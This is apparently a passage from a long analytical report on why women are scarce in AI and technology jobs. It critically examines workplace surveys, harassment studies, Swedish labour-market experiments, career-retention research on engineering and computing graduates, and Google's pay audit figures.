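Much of what West and colleagues blame for the shortage, such as harassment, happens after people start work, so hiring experiments can't measure it. Researchers mostly study it by asking people what they have experienced.

### A survey of people who work in AI

Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) believe their survey, reported in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, is the first extensive one of AI professionals across employers, countries and levels of seniority. They belong to Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI, Queer in AI and LatinX in AI, which are affinity groups (associations for people from underrepresented groups), and to the Deep Learning Indaba, which supports machine learning researchers in Africa. They collected answers between November 2023 and March 2024. Of the 1,260 people who took part, 796 (63%) completed the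 survey, although the paper gives the completion rate as 73%. Slightly more than half of the 796 were at universities, the rest were in industry, and 243 were still studying for a degree.

Respondents read positive statements, such as "I can be myself at work", and chose one of four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Most answers were favourable, and the most common answer to every statement was one of the two favourable options. People generally thought they could meet their career goals with their employer and would recommend it to others. They were less positive about their pay, their ability to switch off from work, and whether they could report misconduct without retaliation. The positive phrasing may have made the results slightly more favourable to employers, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

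The survey also asked about microaggressions, the everyday slights and biased remarks directed at members of marginalised groups. Of the 796 respondents, 384 said they experienced them at work, 327 said they never did, and the others gave no clear answer. That is 48% of all respondents, or 54% of those who gave a clear answer. The statement was "I experience microaggressions because I am part of an underrepresented group", so respondents had to judge both whether they experienced microaggressions and why. A woman whose colleagues keep interrupting her has to decide whether they do it because she is a woman. A man who doesn't belong to any underrepresented group has to answer "never", even if his colleagues are rude to him.

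Nearly two thirds of respondents (65.7%) had never thought of leaving their employer for reasons related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another 19.1% (152 people) had thought of it at least several times a year, though none daily. The questionnaire had no option for people who had thought of it once. The question could also cover employees who thought of leaving because they felt the company did too much about diversity, though such people were probably rare in this sample.

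Women and people of other minority genders made up 77% of the 152 respondents who had thought of leaving several times a year and 70% of all respondents. The 70% seems to include everyone who did not identify as a man, even those who withheld their gender. On that reading, about 21% of this group had thought of leaving that often, compared with 15% of men. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). If gender had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 6% of surveys, and the conventional threshold is 5%. The survey is weak evidence that women and men in AI differ in how often they think of leaving, and missing the threshold does not show that they think of it equally often.

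The clearest gap was by disability. The 92 respondents with a disability or chronic condition thought of leaving much more often than the others (p ≈ 0.00005). Gender does not explain this gap, since similar proportions of men and women in the sample were disabled. Of the 92, 46% did not feel comfortable discussing their physical or cognitive difficulties with their employer. About 41% of those who answered a related question doubted they could ask for adjustments without harming their careers.

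The results on race are harder to interpret. Members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 29% of the people who reported microaggressions and 30% of all respondents, so there was no overall gap on this question. Abdulsalam and colleagues suspect that the large number of white women in the sample hid one. When they analysed men separately from everyone else, race made a difference, especially among women and other minority genders. The survey was designed to look at combinations of traits, as West and colleagues wanted, but it had too few respondents to report on Black women or Hispanic women separately. To keep every group above 30 people, the researchers had to combine white, East Asian and South Asian respondents into one "majority".

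Among the 176 respondents who agreed to describe the microaggressions they had experienced, those from racial minorities more often reported, for example, that people treated them as foreigners in their own country or as likely criminals. Three respondents used the comment box to describe retaliation after reporting misconduct or sexual harassment. Named employees of large technology companies have also publicly complained of such retaliation.

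### Who answers

Abdulsalam and colleagues recruited mainly through the affinity groups' mailing lists and their events at NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference. To attract other people, they held a draw for ten $100 gift cards and asked leaders at Apple, Google and Google DeepMind to encourage their teams to take part. No employer officially supported the survey. Women made up 60.6% of the sample, compared with about 22% of the field.

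The overrepresentation of women in the sample is the easier problem to correct. Roughly 56% of respondents who did not identify as men reported microaggressions, compared with 30% of men. If women had made up 22% of the sample and each group had answered the same way, the overall rate would have been about 36% instead of 48%. The same adjustment lowers the share who had thought of leaving from 19% to 16%.

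Self-selection is harder to correct, because it also occurs among women. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 women in AI have experienced mistreatment, and that 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 10% of the other 700. The survey will include 60 women who report mistreatment and 70 who don't, so the rate will appear to be 46% instead of 30%. Researchers can correct this only if they know how likely each group was to answer. When a survey is sent through mailing lists, they don't even know how many people saw it.

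The survey is also biased in the other direction. It asked about a current employer or one from the past year, so it missed women who had left AI earlier, some of them perhaps because of how their colleagues behaved. If a company drove out the women who complained, a survey of those who remained could make it look better than it was.

Comparisons between groups within the sample are safer than totals, but they depend on unhappy people being equally overrepresented in each group, which may not be true of men and women here. A man who fills in a survey from Women in Machine Learning probably cares more about the subject than most men in AI, and may have noticed more problems. Other men may have responded for the gift cards. Respondents who withheld their gender, race, sexual orientation or disability status gave more favourable answers than any other group, and Abdulsalam and colleagues suspect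 that many of them took part mainly for the prize.

The survey was also too small to compare most employers. Abdulsalam and colleagues had enough answers to report results only for Google DeepMind (67 respondents), Google (42) and Apple (30), and none differed significantly from the rest. An earlier survey by Queer in AI had a more severe version of the same recruitment problem, because it covered only the group's own members. In 2020, more than 40% of respondents said they had experienced discrimination or harassment as a queer person at work or school, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*.

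### Women in European technology

In 2026 McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on organisation and staffing, published a larger study, *Women in tech and AI in Europe*. In it, 49% of women said they had experienced sexism or bias in the past year, down two percentage points from the year before, and 82% said they had to prove themselves more than men. The report also states that women receive 44% more requests than men for tasks that performance reviews ignore, such as organising events and settling disputes, and estimates that the average woman spends 200 more hours a year than a man on work that does not help her career. If that is right, an employer could judge everyone by the same standard and still promote fewer women, because they would have had less time for work that counts towards promotion.

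McKinsey's survey figures may not describe Europe. Web Summit, which runs technology conferences, also surveys women every year. According to PC Tech Magazine's *Web Summit Report Highlights Growing Confidence of Women in Tech*, 49% of the 671 women who answered in 2025 had experienced sexism at work, down from 51%, and 82% felt they had to outperform men to be taken seriously. These figures match McKinsey's so closely, including the two-point fall, that they probably come from the same survey. If so, the respondents were members of Web Summit's own network for women in technology and came from five continents. The two publications would also count as one piece of evidence, with much the same self-selection as the AI survey.

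McKinsey's workforce figures come from four million LinkedIn profiles and other data, according to *Why women are disappearing from Europe's tech workforce* (Desmarais, 2026). Its analysts estimated that women's share of technical jobs fell from 22% in 2023 to 19% in 2025, while their share of bachelor's degrees in the relevant subjects rose slightly to 33%. Across the 27 countries of the European Union, they found no relationship between women's share of STEM graduates and their share of technology workers. In Sweden and France, women earn about 40% of STEM degrees but hold a quarter or less of technology jobs, while in Latvia and Finland they earn less than 35% of the degrees and hold between 35% and 40% of the jobs.

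A simple pipeline explanation would predict that countries with more women graduates have more women in technology, so this finding is evidence against it. The evidence is only moderate because STEM degrees include biology as well as computing. McKinsey's report also gives women's share of product managers as 39% in one place and 29% in another, so some of its numbers need to be used with care.

McKinsey concludes that culture is "the strongest predictor of whether women stay in tech and advance", and that microaggressions and workplace culture are bigger obstacles than having children. Asking women how often they have experienced sexism cannot establish either claim. That would require comparing who stayed and who left under good and bad conditions, and measuring the effect of children as well. McKinsey itself reports that 42% of women who voluntarily leave the workforce give caring for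 others as their reason for not returning. It also recommends a company-wide programme of changes to culture, training and operations, which is the kind of work consultancies sell. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

### What counts as harassment

In several surveys, about half of women in technology reported sexism or gender discrimination. In Web Summit's *2024 women in tech survey* (2024), 50.8% reported sexism at work. In a study by ISACA, an association for IT professionals, 47% reported gender discrimination, according to Europa Press' *El 47% de las mujeres del sector tecnológico ha sufrido discriminación* (2026).

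| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | People in AI, 61% of them women | Microaggressions because they belong to an underrepresented group | 48% |
| McKinsey | Women in technology | Sexism or bias in the past year | 49% |
| Web Summit | Women in its own network, 2024 | Sexism at work | 51% |
| Europa Press, on ISACA's study | Women in technology | Gender discrimination at work | 47% |
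| US National Academies' review, 2018 | Women students in science, engineering and medicine | Sexual harassment | 20% to 50% |

The agreement among the first four rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions are about different things. A joke about women drivers is sexism but probably not discrimination, and a lower salary is discrimination even if nobody makes sexist remarks. The rate also depends on whether a survey asks about a year or a career. If 10% of women in a workplace met harassment in any given year, and each year were independent of the last, 65% would have met it at least once in ten years.

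The National Academies' review is the standard summary for American universities. It found that more than half of women faculty and staff had experienced sexual harassment, and West and colleagues cite its range for students, 20% to 50%. The review counted three kinds of behaviour as sexual harassment: gender harassment (hostile or demeaning treatment of women as women), unwanted sexual attention, and sexual coercion, such as making a good grade depend on sex. Gender harassment is by far the most common, so most of these women described something quite different from sexual advances.

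The wording of a survey question can more than double the reported rate of sexual harassment. In 2003, Remus Ilies and colleagues pooled American surveys and found that 24% of women said they had been sexually harassed at work when asked directly, while 58% reported at least one behaviour when given a list of specific examples. The direct question misses women who would not call what happened to them harassment, and the list counts some incidents that the women themselves thought trivial, so neither figure is simply the true rate. Most researchers prefer the list because it depends less on what each woman understands by harassment.

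The review also gives figures for the objection to the workplace explanation that bad treatment has not kept women out of medicine. In a survey at the University of Texas System, about 20% of women students in science, more than a quarter in engineering and more than 40% in medicine reported harassment by faculty or staff. Yet women make up more than half of American medical students.

Supporters of the workplace explanation can reasonably reply that a medical student has more reason to put up with harassment. She is working towards a licence and a secure, well-paid profession, and half of her classmates are women. An engineering student can change subjects more easily and has fewer allies. But if this is right, the effect of harassment depends on what else a field offers, so researchers cannot tell how many women AI has lost to harassment just by counting, however accurately, those who have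 experienced it. They also need to know how people respond to it.

### Harassment and the choice of workplace

Folke and Rickne (2023), in *Sexual Harassment and Gender Inequality in the Labor Market*, combined a Swedish government survey with official registers of who works where, and ran an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical jobs. Their data cover the whole Swedish workforce, not AI or technology in particular.

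Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, surveys a representative sample of workers every two years about their working conditions. From 1999 to 2007 it asked whether managers or colleagues had, in the past twelve months, made unwelcome advances or offensive sexual allusions, and whether they had degraded the respondent because of his or her gender. Folke and Rickne point out that the two questions sit among more than a hundred others, so concern about harassment does not affect who takes part, and that employers do not know which of their staff are in the sample. The first question uses the words "sexual harassment" and both give few examples, which probably makes the rates too low. This is less of a problem for comparing workplaces than for measuring how common harassment is overall.

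The registers list everyone employed at each respondent's workplace, so Folke and Rickne could calculate the proportion of men there. *Sexual harassment leads to economic inequality* (Rickne and Folke, 2024) reports that about 5% of women had experienced harassment in workplaces where a tenth of the staff were men, and 25% where nine tenths were. The pattern was reversed for men, with about 3% having experienced harassment in male-dominated workplaces and between 10% and 15% where at most a tenth of the staff were men. Overall, women were three times as likely as men to report harassment.

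Folke and Rickne checked whether people who are outnumbered simply complain more about everything, and found that they did not report more of other kinds of mistreatment. In a follow-up, *Sexual Harassment across Occupations*, Folke and Rickne (2025) attribute the pattern partly to contact, because someone in the minority meets more people of the opposite sex in a working day. They also think some colleagues punish people for taking a job traditionally held by the other sex.

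Male-dominated workplaces, where women run the greatest risk of harassment, also pay better. Folke and Rickne estimate that a workplace with more than 80% men pays 9% more for the same work than one with 80% women.

To find out whether the risk of sexual harassment affects people's choices, Folke and Rickne showed nearly 4,000 employed Swedes three pairs of imaginary job offers and asked which job in each pair they preferred. The offers varied at random in salary, opportunities to develop, control over working hours and the working environment. Some descriptions of the environment mentioned an incident, such as groping, persistent talk about someone's sex life, or a claim that one gender was less suited to the work. The descriptions never used the term "sexual harassment", so respondents had to judge the incident itself.

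Because salaries also varied at random, Folke and Rickne could calculate what pay cut would reduce the chance of people choosing a job as much as an incident did. The equivalent cut was about 10% on average, for both women and men. It was 17% when the victim was of the respondent's own sex and 6% otherwise. To a woman who has heard that someone harassed a woman at a workplace, a job there paying 40,000 kronor a month is about as attractive as a job paying 33,200 kronor at a workplace with no such story.

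The 10% figure is the most reliable of these results because Folke and Rickne randomly assigned who read about an incident. The contrast between 17% and 6% is less reliable because they did not randomly assign the victim's sex. To keep the stories realistic, they had people in female-dominated workplaces read about a male victim and everyone else read about a female one. The women who read about a female victim therefore worked with more men than those who read about a male victim, and may have differed in other ways. The jobs were also imaginary, and people may care more about an incident when answering a questionnaire than when they need a salary.

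According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Discrimination in Work Conditions* (2026), register data show that women who reported harassment were about five percentage points more likely than other women to have left their workplace three years later. The gap for men was about three points. The women tended to move to workplaces with lower wages and more female colleagues, but men's moves showed no such pattern. This part of the study is not an experiment, and workplaces with harassment may have other faults that make people leave. However, the gap remained large when Folke and Rickne compared people with similar jobs and backgrounds and accounted for other mistreatment. VoxEU reports that people who had experienced harassment were also twice as likely to be dissatisfied with their job or to intend to leave it, which suggests that employers did not make up for the harassment in other ways.

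These figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter in AI. Women were 18% of recent American hires as members of technical staff, so their typical workplace might be 82% men. If women's risk there followed the Swedish pattern, rising evenly between the two workplaces described above, about 23 of every 100 women would report harassment in a given year. If harassment raised those 23 women's chance of leaving within three years by five percentage points, about one more of them would leave. Five points is a fifth of the normal rate, so about 25 of the 100 would have left anyway.

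By this estimate, the departure of harassment victims explains very little of the shortage. The true effect is probably larger, because the estimate counts only one year's incidents, uses rates that are probably too low and omits colleagues who leave after witnessing harassment. But the Swedish women who left a workplace mostly moved to another employer, and an engineer who moves from one AI company to another still works in AI. Studies that follow people's careers are needed to measure how many leave the field.

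The deterrent effect could be more important because it reaches everyone who hears about an incident, and more than two thirds of the people in the experiment knew of at least one case in their industry. For a woman choosing between two workplaces, the 17% penalty may outweigh the extra 9% that the male-dominated one pays. In AI, however, a 17% cut would make the $223,000 median for a member of technical staff equivalent to about $185,000, which is still far more than most other jobs pay. Harassment could easily put off women with a similar offer elsewhere, but it is unlikely to stop a woman in a $100,000 job from applying.

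The Swedish results also connect the two explanations. Women's risk of harassment rises as their share of the staff falls, so a shortage of women that began in schools can make workplaces worse, which can then deter more women. Companies have little commercial reason to address this as long as most of their applicants are men, because men in the experiment discounted a job by only about 6% when the harassment victim was a woman. Folke and Rickne therefore suggest trying to change bystanders' attitudes, for instance through training, though whether such training works is a separate question.

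## Studies that follow careers to see who leaves

To measure how many women a field loses, researchers have to find out where people went after they quit. Where they went matters for the workplace explanation because West and colleagues say bad conditions make people leave AI altogether. Their main statistic on this is that almost half of women eventually leave technology, over twice the share of men.

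### Where "almost half" comes from

West and colleagues took the statistic from Ashcraft, McLain and Eger's *Women in Tech* (2016), a report by the National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT), an American non-profit organisation. *Women in Tech* gives quit rates in the high-tech industry of 41% for women and 17% for men. Those numbers come from *The Athena Factor*, a 2008 study that the economist Sylvia Ann Hewlett led at the Center for Work-Life Policy in New York.

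Hewlett's team surveyed nearly 2,500 men and women who had worked in science, engineering or technology, according to NCWIT's *Sex and the City*. Cassell (2008) adds in *The Athena Factor*, an article on the study's release, that the work took two years and included four online surveys, 28 focus groups and individual interviews. The quit rates therefore seem to be the shares of respondents who had quit by the time they answered, rather than yearly rates, and there is no sign that the team followed anyone from a first job onwards.

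The women had quit jobs at private companies but had not necessarily left the field. Hewlett's organisation, now called Coqual, restated its finding in *Athena Factor 2.0*, reporting that 52% of highly qualified women at science, engineering and technology companies "quit their jobs". In an interview for IT World Canada's *Why women quit technology careers*, Hewlett described the same 52% as talent that "drops out", with a peak between the ages of 35 and 40.

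Ashcraft and colleagues also report where the women went. Of those who left private companies, 49% still used their technical training, either in self-employment or at a start-up, government body or non-profit organisation. Another 31% had non-technical jobs, sometimes with the same employer, and 20% were taking time out of the workforce. If the same split applied to the 41% who left in high tech, only about 21% of the women in that sector had stopped doing technical work. They give no matching breakdown for men, so we cannot tell from their figures whether women left the field at twice the men's rate.

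The claim became stronger as people repeated it. *The Real Reason Women Quit Tech (and How to Address It)* (Thomas, 2016), a widely read essay by a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, used the 41% and 17% as rates of quitting the tech industry. Three years later, West and colleagues wrote that women "leave the field". The earlier illustration in which women leave at twice men's yearly rate therefore has no solid source.

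Hewlett's organisation surveyed another 5,685 graduates in the United States, Brazil, China and India in 2013, according to the Center for Talent Innovation's *New Study Cites Gender Bias in Science Engineering Technology Fields* (2014). The EEOC's *Diversity in High Tech* reports that 32% of women and 22% of men said they were likely to leave within a year, probably based on that survey. These figures measure intentions, and many people who intend to leave a job are still there a year later.

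### Women in STEM jobs and women in other professions

*What's So Special about STEM?* (Glass, Sassler, Levitte and colleagues, 2013) followed careers using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began tracking Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979 and continued into their middle age. The study compared 258 women in STEM occupations with 842 women in other professional and managerial jobs, according to Campus Technology's *High Career Turnover Rates for Women in STEM Fields* (2013).

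According to Ashcraft and colleagues, roughly half of the women in STEM had left the field after about twelve years, while only about a fifth of the women in other professions left theirs over the study's thirty years. The women in STEM were especially likely to leave early in their careers. Few women in either group stopped working, so most of those who left STEM took other jobs. Marriage, children and job characteristics did not explain the difference between the groups.

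This is better evidence for "almost half" than Hewlett's survey, but it includes no men. It shows that women left STEM at a higher rate than they left other professions, but not whether they left STEM at a higher rate than men did, which determines whether leaving lowers women's share of the field. Men leave technical work in large numbers too. In a 2019 working paper summarised in *STEM Perspectives* (2021), David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that over 30% of male and female graduates in applied STEM subjects who enter a STEM job leave by the age of 40. Almost 40% of graduates in these subjects never enter one.

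The comparison may also be uneven. If the researchers treated all the other professions as one field, a programmer who became a personnel manager would count as having left, while a teacher who made the same move would not. The more narrowly a field is defined, the more job changes count as leaving it, even if nobody is unhappy.

Nadya Fouad and colleagues (2012) compared women who left engineering with women who stayed. According to a summary by Ashcraft and colleagues, they surveyed about 5,500 women with engineering degrees. More than half were working as engineers, about a quarter had left after some years and about a quarter had never entered the field. Leavers and stayers had studied similar subjects, were equally likely to be married with children, and were equally interested in engineering and equally confident in their skills. But leavers were less likely to report training, a supportive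 manager or help balancing work with other responsibilities, and more likely to report managers who undermined them.

This finding counts against the view that women leave because engineering never suited them, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Women who have left a job may remember it as worse than it was, and women who have stayed have a reason to think well of theirs. Avoiding this bias would have required Fouad and colleagues to question the women before any of them left.

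### Women and men with the same degree

The economist Jennifer Hunt used large national surveys of American graduates from 1993 and 2003 to study people whose highest degree was in engineering. Her paper, released as a working paper in 2010 and published in a journal in 2016, counts them as retained if they had a job related to that degree. Kahn and Ginther (2015), in *Are recent cohorts of women with engineering bachelors less likely to stay in engineering?*, summarise the result as a gap of about 10% between women's and men's retention. Women who had stopped working accounted for about 70% of the gap.

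Hunt also compared engineering with other fields. With age, race and level of degree held constant, women who had studied engineering were about one percentage point more likely to be working than women who had studied other fields, but those who were working were about five points less likely to have a job related to their degree. Hunt attributed about 60% of the excess departures from engineering to women's dissatisfaction with pay and promotion, and much less to family.

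Dissatisfaction with pay and promotion supports the workplace explanation, since employers decide who gets a rise. But Hunt found that women were more likely to leave any field with a high proportion of men, and that this pattern more than accounted for their higher rate of leaving engineering. Problems with pay and promotion therefore seem common to male-dominated fields. Dissatisfaction also does not prove unfairness, because someone can be disappointed with a fair salary after seeing a better offer elsewhere.

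Kahn and Ginther studied whether the gap was growing. They used eight rounds of a National Science Foundation survey, from 1993 to 2010, to follow 28,117 people who had earned a first engineering degree between 1985 and 2009. Some people appeared in up to four rounds. Earlier researchers had mostly used data from a single year. In such data, people ten years out of university belong to a different generation from those one year out, so a difference between generations can look like a change over a career.

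In the 2010 data, women who had graduated within the previous 30 years were 7.8 percentage points less likely than men to be working in engineering or studying for a further engineering degree. Most of this gap came from women who were not working (19.2%, compared with 5.6% of men) or worked part-time (12.7%, compared with 4.1%). Among full-time workers the gap was 1.6 points, and there was no gap among those seven to eight years past graduation once Kahn and Ginther controlled for race and branch of engineering. The gap showed no steady trend from the oldest to the youngest graduates, but women who graduated between 1998 and 2001 were unusually likely to leave.

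Their percentages imply that roughly 30% of the women and 38% of the men were still in engineering. If women were a fifth of the graduates, they would be about 16.5% of those who remained. If the full-time gap of 1.6 points were the only difference, they would be about 19%. Leaving therefore lowers women's share by a few points, but the gap between a fifth and a half already existed at graduation.

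Restricting the comparison to full-time workers may hide some of the workplace effects that West and colleagues are looking for. It leaves out a woman who stops working because her employer won't shorten her hours or because her manager bullies her. Kahn and Ginther report that only 5.7% of engineering graduates worked part-time, compared with 14.4% of graduates in other STEM subjects, and suggest that employers' insensitivity to women's needs may be one reason part-time engineering jobs are scarce. The 1.6 points are the best estimate of the difference in leaving rates between women and men who keep working full-time, but the 7.8 points are a better estimate of what engineering loses.

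Their definition also excludes computing. An electrical engineer who becomes a software developer counts as having left engineering, even though the move may lead her into AI. This exclusion is large, since the United States had 2.31 million full-time computing jobs in 2010 and 1.73 million in engineering. Kahn and Ginther found, however, that women who left engineering were as likely as men who left to stay in mathematical STEM jobs.

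The evidence on computing itself is thinner, and it looks worse for women. *Engagement, Persistence, and Gender in Computer Science* cites a 2015 report by Corbett and Hill that put retention in computing and related professions over the first four years after a first degree at 57% for men and 28% for women. If women were a quarter of graduates, a gap that size would leave them as about 14% of those in the profession. But the figures may include graduates who never took a computing job, in which case they reflect hiring and career choice as well as leaving.

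### New parents

Women's exits from the workforce are closely tied to childbirth, and Kahn and Ginther found that single women without children were more likely than men to remain in engineering jobs. Erin Cech and Mary Blair-Loy (2019) used National Science Foundation data from 2003 to 2010 to compare full-time STEM professionals who had a first child with those who remained childless. After having their first child, 43% of the women and 23% of the men left full-time STEM work.

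UC San Diego's *STEM Career v. Parenting?* reports that about one new mother in ten stayed in STEM part-time and roughly a third left STEM entirely. New mothers were also more likely than new fathers to stop working. The report adds that part-time jobs usually pay substantially less per hour and offer fewer chances of promotion. Blair-Loy wants employers to create well-paid part-time jobs and routes back to full-time ones.

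This finding is compatible with Glass and colleagues' finding that family did not explain why women left STEM, though the two seem to conflict. Glass and colleagues asked why women in STEM left more often than women in other professions. Women in other professions have children too, so having children could lead many women to leave both groups and still explain none of the difference between them. Cech and Blair-Loy compared mothers with fathers, whose careers change much less when a child arrives.

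The 43% figure doesn't clearly support either explanation. If a woman left because she would rather be at home with her baby, it would be odd to blame her employer, but if she wanted to work three days a week and found no such job, she left because of how employers organise the work. The survey doesn't show which reason is more common. The 23% of new fathers who also left full-time STEM suggest that the work is hard to combine with having children for some men too.

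### Why the answers differ

| Study | People studied | Comparison group | What counted as leaving | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett's survey, in Ashcraft and colleagues | People who had worked in technical fields | Men | Quitting a job in high tech | 41% of women, 17% of men |
| Glass and colleagues | 258 women in STEM jobs | 842 women in other professions | Leaving the occupational field | About 50%, compared with 20% |
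| Hunt | People whose highest degree was in engineering | Men; graduates in other fields | Not having a job related to the degree | Gap of about 10% with men |
| Kahn and Ginther | Engineering graduates | Men | Not working or studying in engineering | Gap of 7.8 points; 1.6 among full-time workers |
| Cech and Blair-Loy | New parents in STEM | New fathers; childless professionals | Leaving full-time STEM work | 43% of mothers, 23% of fathers |

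The results depend heavily on how each study defines leaving. Hewlett's respondents could count as leavers while doing the same job for the government, whereas Hunt would have counted them as retained. The results also depend on where each study starts. Glass and colleagues started with women who already had STEM jobs. Hunt's study and Kahn and Ginther's started with people who had earned degrees, so their non-engineers include people who never took an engineering job. A gap measured from the degree therefore reflects both recruitment and retention.

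Cohort probably matters less than people often assume. The women Glass and colleagues followed were born between about 1957 and 1965 and started work in the 1980s, when other researchers also found large differences between the sexes. Employers may have improved since then, but Kahn and Ginther found no steady change among people who graduated from 1985 onwards. Most of the disagreement between the later studies must therefore come from what the researchers counted and whom they compared.

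The Society of Women Engineers surveyed former students at 21 colleges and found a ten-point gap between men and women, 90% of which it attributed to women leaving the labour force. A small study of 560 engineering graduates, 80 of them women, found that employed women were more likely than men to be in engineering ten years later. Taken together, the comparisons with men show that women do leave engineering at a higher rate, but the difference is much smaller than West and colleagues' phrase "more than double" implies. The comparison for computing, the field nearest to AI, is the least reliable.

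### Leaks during education and arrivals from outside

For students, too, whether they leave is a separate question from where they go. *Engagement, Persistence, and Gender in Computer Science* cites an estimate that 48% of American students who entered STEM degrees between 2004 and 2009 had left by spring 2009. Women were more likely than men to switch to another subject (32% against 26%), but men were more likely to drop out of university (24% against 14%). In total, 46% of women and 50% of men left. A study that counted only switching would find that STEM degrees lose a larger share of women than men, although the total loss is slightly larger among men.

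David Miller and Jonathan Wai (2015) analyzed thirty years of degrees to study the step from bachelor's degree to doctorate. Women with STEM bachelor's degrees from the 1970s and 1980s were less likely than men to go on to a STEM doctorate, but the gap closed in the 1990s. The editorial *Underrepresentation of Women in Science* contrasts this result with the traditional leaky pipeline. The result fits the recent computing figures, in which women's share barely changes between the bachelor's degree and the doctorate.

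Cannady and colleagues argue that the pipeline model has a more basic problem because people also enter science and engineering late. Nearly half of the people in their data who became scientists or engineers did not follow the pipeline's sequence of stages. The model also hid differences between fields. They propose a "pathway" metaphor instead, with four typical trajectories.

A field that loses many women can replace them if it lets others join later. Suppose 100 women and 300 men enter a field, and 30 women and 60 men leave. Women's share falls from 25% to about 23%. If 30 women and 30 men then join from physics or statistics, it rises to 27%. A study that tracked only leavers would find that women left at one and a half times the men's rate, but would miss the rise in their share.

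### Reasons people give afterwards

None of the surveys that follow careers covers harassment or stereotyping in much detail. *Tech Leavers Study* (Scott, Kapor Klein and Onovakpuri, 2017) does. It was produced for the Kapor Center, a Californian organisation that promotes diversity in technology. Harris Poll surveyed 2,006 American adults who had voluntarily left a job in a technology company, or a technical role elsewhere, in the previous three years.

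Thirty-seven per cent rated unfairness or mistreatment as a major reason for leaving, a larger share than for any other reason. This ranking is uncertain. Scott and colleagues asked respondents to rate unfairness from 1 to 10 and counted scores of 8 or above, but they seem to have offered the other reasons as a list to choose from. A higher cut-off could have put unfairness below "seeking better opportunity", which 35% chose.

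| Group | Share citing unfairness as a major reason |
|---|---|
| All men | 40% |
| All women | 31% |
| Black, Hispanic and Native American men | 40% |
| White and Asian men | 38% |
| Women of colour from underrepresented groups | 36% |
| White and Asian women | 28% |

Men cited unfairness as a reason for leaving more often than women did (40% against 31%), although women reported experiencing and seeing more of it. Everyone in the sample had left a job, so the survey doesn't show whether unfairness drives out a larger proportion of men or of women. If women and men left at the same rate, companies would lose a larger proportion of their men to unfairness. They would lose a larger proportion of their women only if women's overall leaving rate were more than 29% higher than men's (40 ÷ 31).

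The kind of unfairness varied more by race than the overall amount did. Nearly a quarter of men and women from underrepresented ethnic groups had experienced stereotyping, about twice the rate among white and Asian employees. Thirty per cent of the women in those groups said their employer had passed them over for promotion, compared with 22% of white and Asian women. Employees who experienced more stereotyping and bullying had stayed in their jobs for less time. Yet similar shares of white and Black leavers, 35% and 34%, cited unfairness as a major reason for leaving. The share was highest, at 44%, among Asian leavers, who are not underrepresented in the industry.

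The reasons people later give for leaving are weak evidence of why they left, as Scott and colleagues partly acknowledge. A former employee has to sum up months of irritation in one answer, perhaps two years later, and has good reason to prefer an account in which the company behaved badly. Memory can also err the other way, as with the Carnegie Mellon students whose exit interviews left out their earlier loss of confidence. When Scott and colleagues asked what would have persuaded people to stay, 62% said a more respectful workplace and 73% said more money.

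The study's largest gap is that it surveyed no one who stayed. Seventy-eight per cent of leavers reported some form of unfair treatment, but without the rate among colleagues who stayed, we can't tell whether leavers were treated worse. Respondents had left a job, but not necessarily the field, and about a third of them had not held technical roles.

### Tracking AI staff

Most research on AI careers lacks the long-running surveys that engineering has. *Where Are the Women?* (2021), by Erin Young, Judy Wajcman and Laila Sprejer of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, comes closest to filling this gap. They analysed online career profiles and found that women in AI and data science jobs in the technology industry changed jobs more often than men and were more likely to leave the industry. This is the most direct support for West and colleagues' claim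 about leaving, because it separates changing employer from leaving the industry and covers people in AI and data science.

Online profiles are an imperfect record of who leaves. Someone who stops working may never update her profile, and a researcher would then count her as still employed. If more women than men stop working, as they do in engineering, profiles will understate the gap in departures. A data scientist who moves from a software company to a hospital has left the technology industry but may still be doing the same work.

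As late as 2025, *Bridging the Divide* called the evidence "inadequate for investigating the career trajectories of women and men" in AI and data science. Government statistics lack detailed job titles, and many datasets come from companies that keep their methods private. The survey of AI professionals found that 19% had thought of leaving their employer at least several times a year, but it did not follow them to see who left.

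Racial differences in who leaves are even harder to study. West and colleagues report that Black employees had the highest attrition of any racial group at Google in 2018, but this again counts everyone who left the company, whether or not they stayed in the field. The National Science Foundation survey includes extra people from underrepresented minorities, so researchers could in principle compare how long Black, Hispanic and white graduates stay in technical work. Kahn and Ginther used race only to refine their comparison of women and men, but it explained part of the gender gap in retention, which implies that retention in engineering differs between racial groups.

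## Pay records, lawsuits and worker protests

Hunt attributed most of women's excess departures from engineering to dissatisfaction with pay and promotion, but her survey data could not show whether employers had treated these women unfairly. Payroll records and court documents can sometimes show what an employer did, because they come from inside companies. Much of the public material on companies that build AI concerns Google, and it covers all staff or all engineers rather than AI researchers.

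### Six to seven standard deviations

As evidence of unfair pay, West and colleagues cite a Department of Labor audit that found "six to seven standard deviations" between men's and women's pay in nearly every job category at Google. The department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which checked whether government contractors discriminated, began the audit at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, in 2015. Google gave the office pay data on about 21,000 employees.

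At a hearing in April 2017, Janette Wipper, an OFCCP regional director, testified that the auditors had found "systemic compensation disparities against women pretty much across the entire workforce". The number came from Janet Herold, a lawyer for the department, whom Wired quoted that July, according to a footnote in the complaint from a later lawsuit (Docket Alarm, 2017). West and colleagues were therefore repeating what a lawyer for one side had told a journalist, not a published finding.

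The phrase is easy to misread. A standard deviation usually measures how widely individuals differ, and on that reading nearly every man at Google would earn more than nearly every woman. Lawyers use the phrase for something else. The auditors ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much less women earn than men who are similar in measured respects. They then divided the estimated gap by the amount it would typically vary through chance alone:

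number of standard deviations = g ÷ (s × √(1/w + 1/m))

Here g is the estimated gap, s is how much pay varies among similar people, and w and m are the numbers of women and men. The result grows with both the gap and the number of employees. The table shows the gap that would produce 6.5 standard deviations at each of three group sizes, if similar people's pay typically varies by 20%.

| Women | Men | Gap in pay |
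|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.7% |
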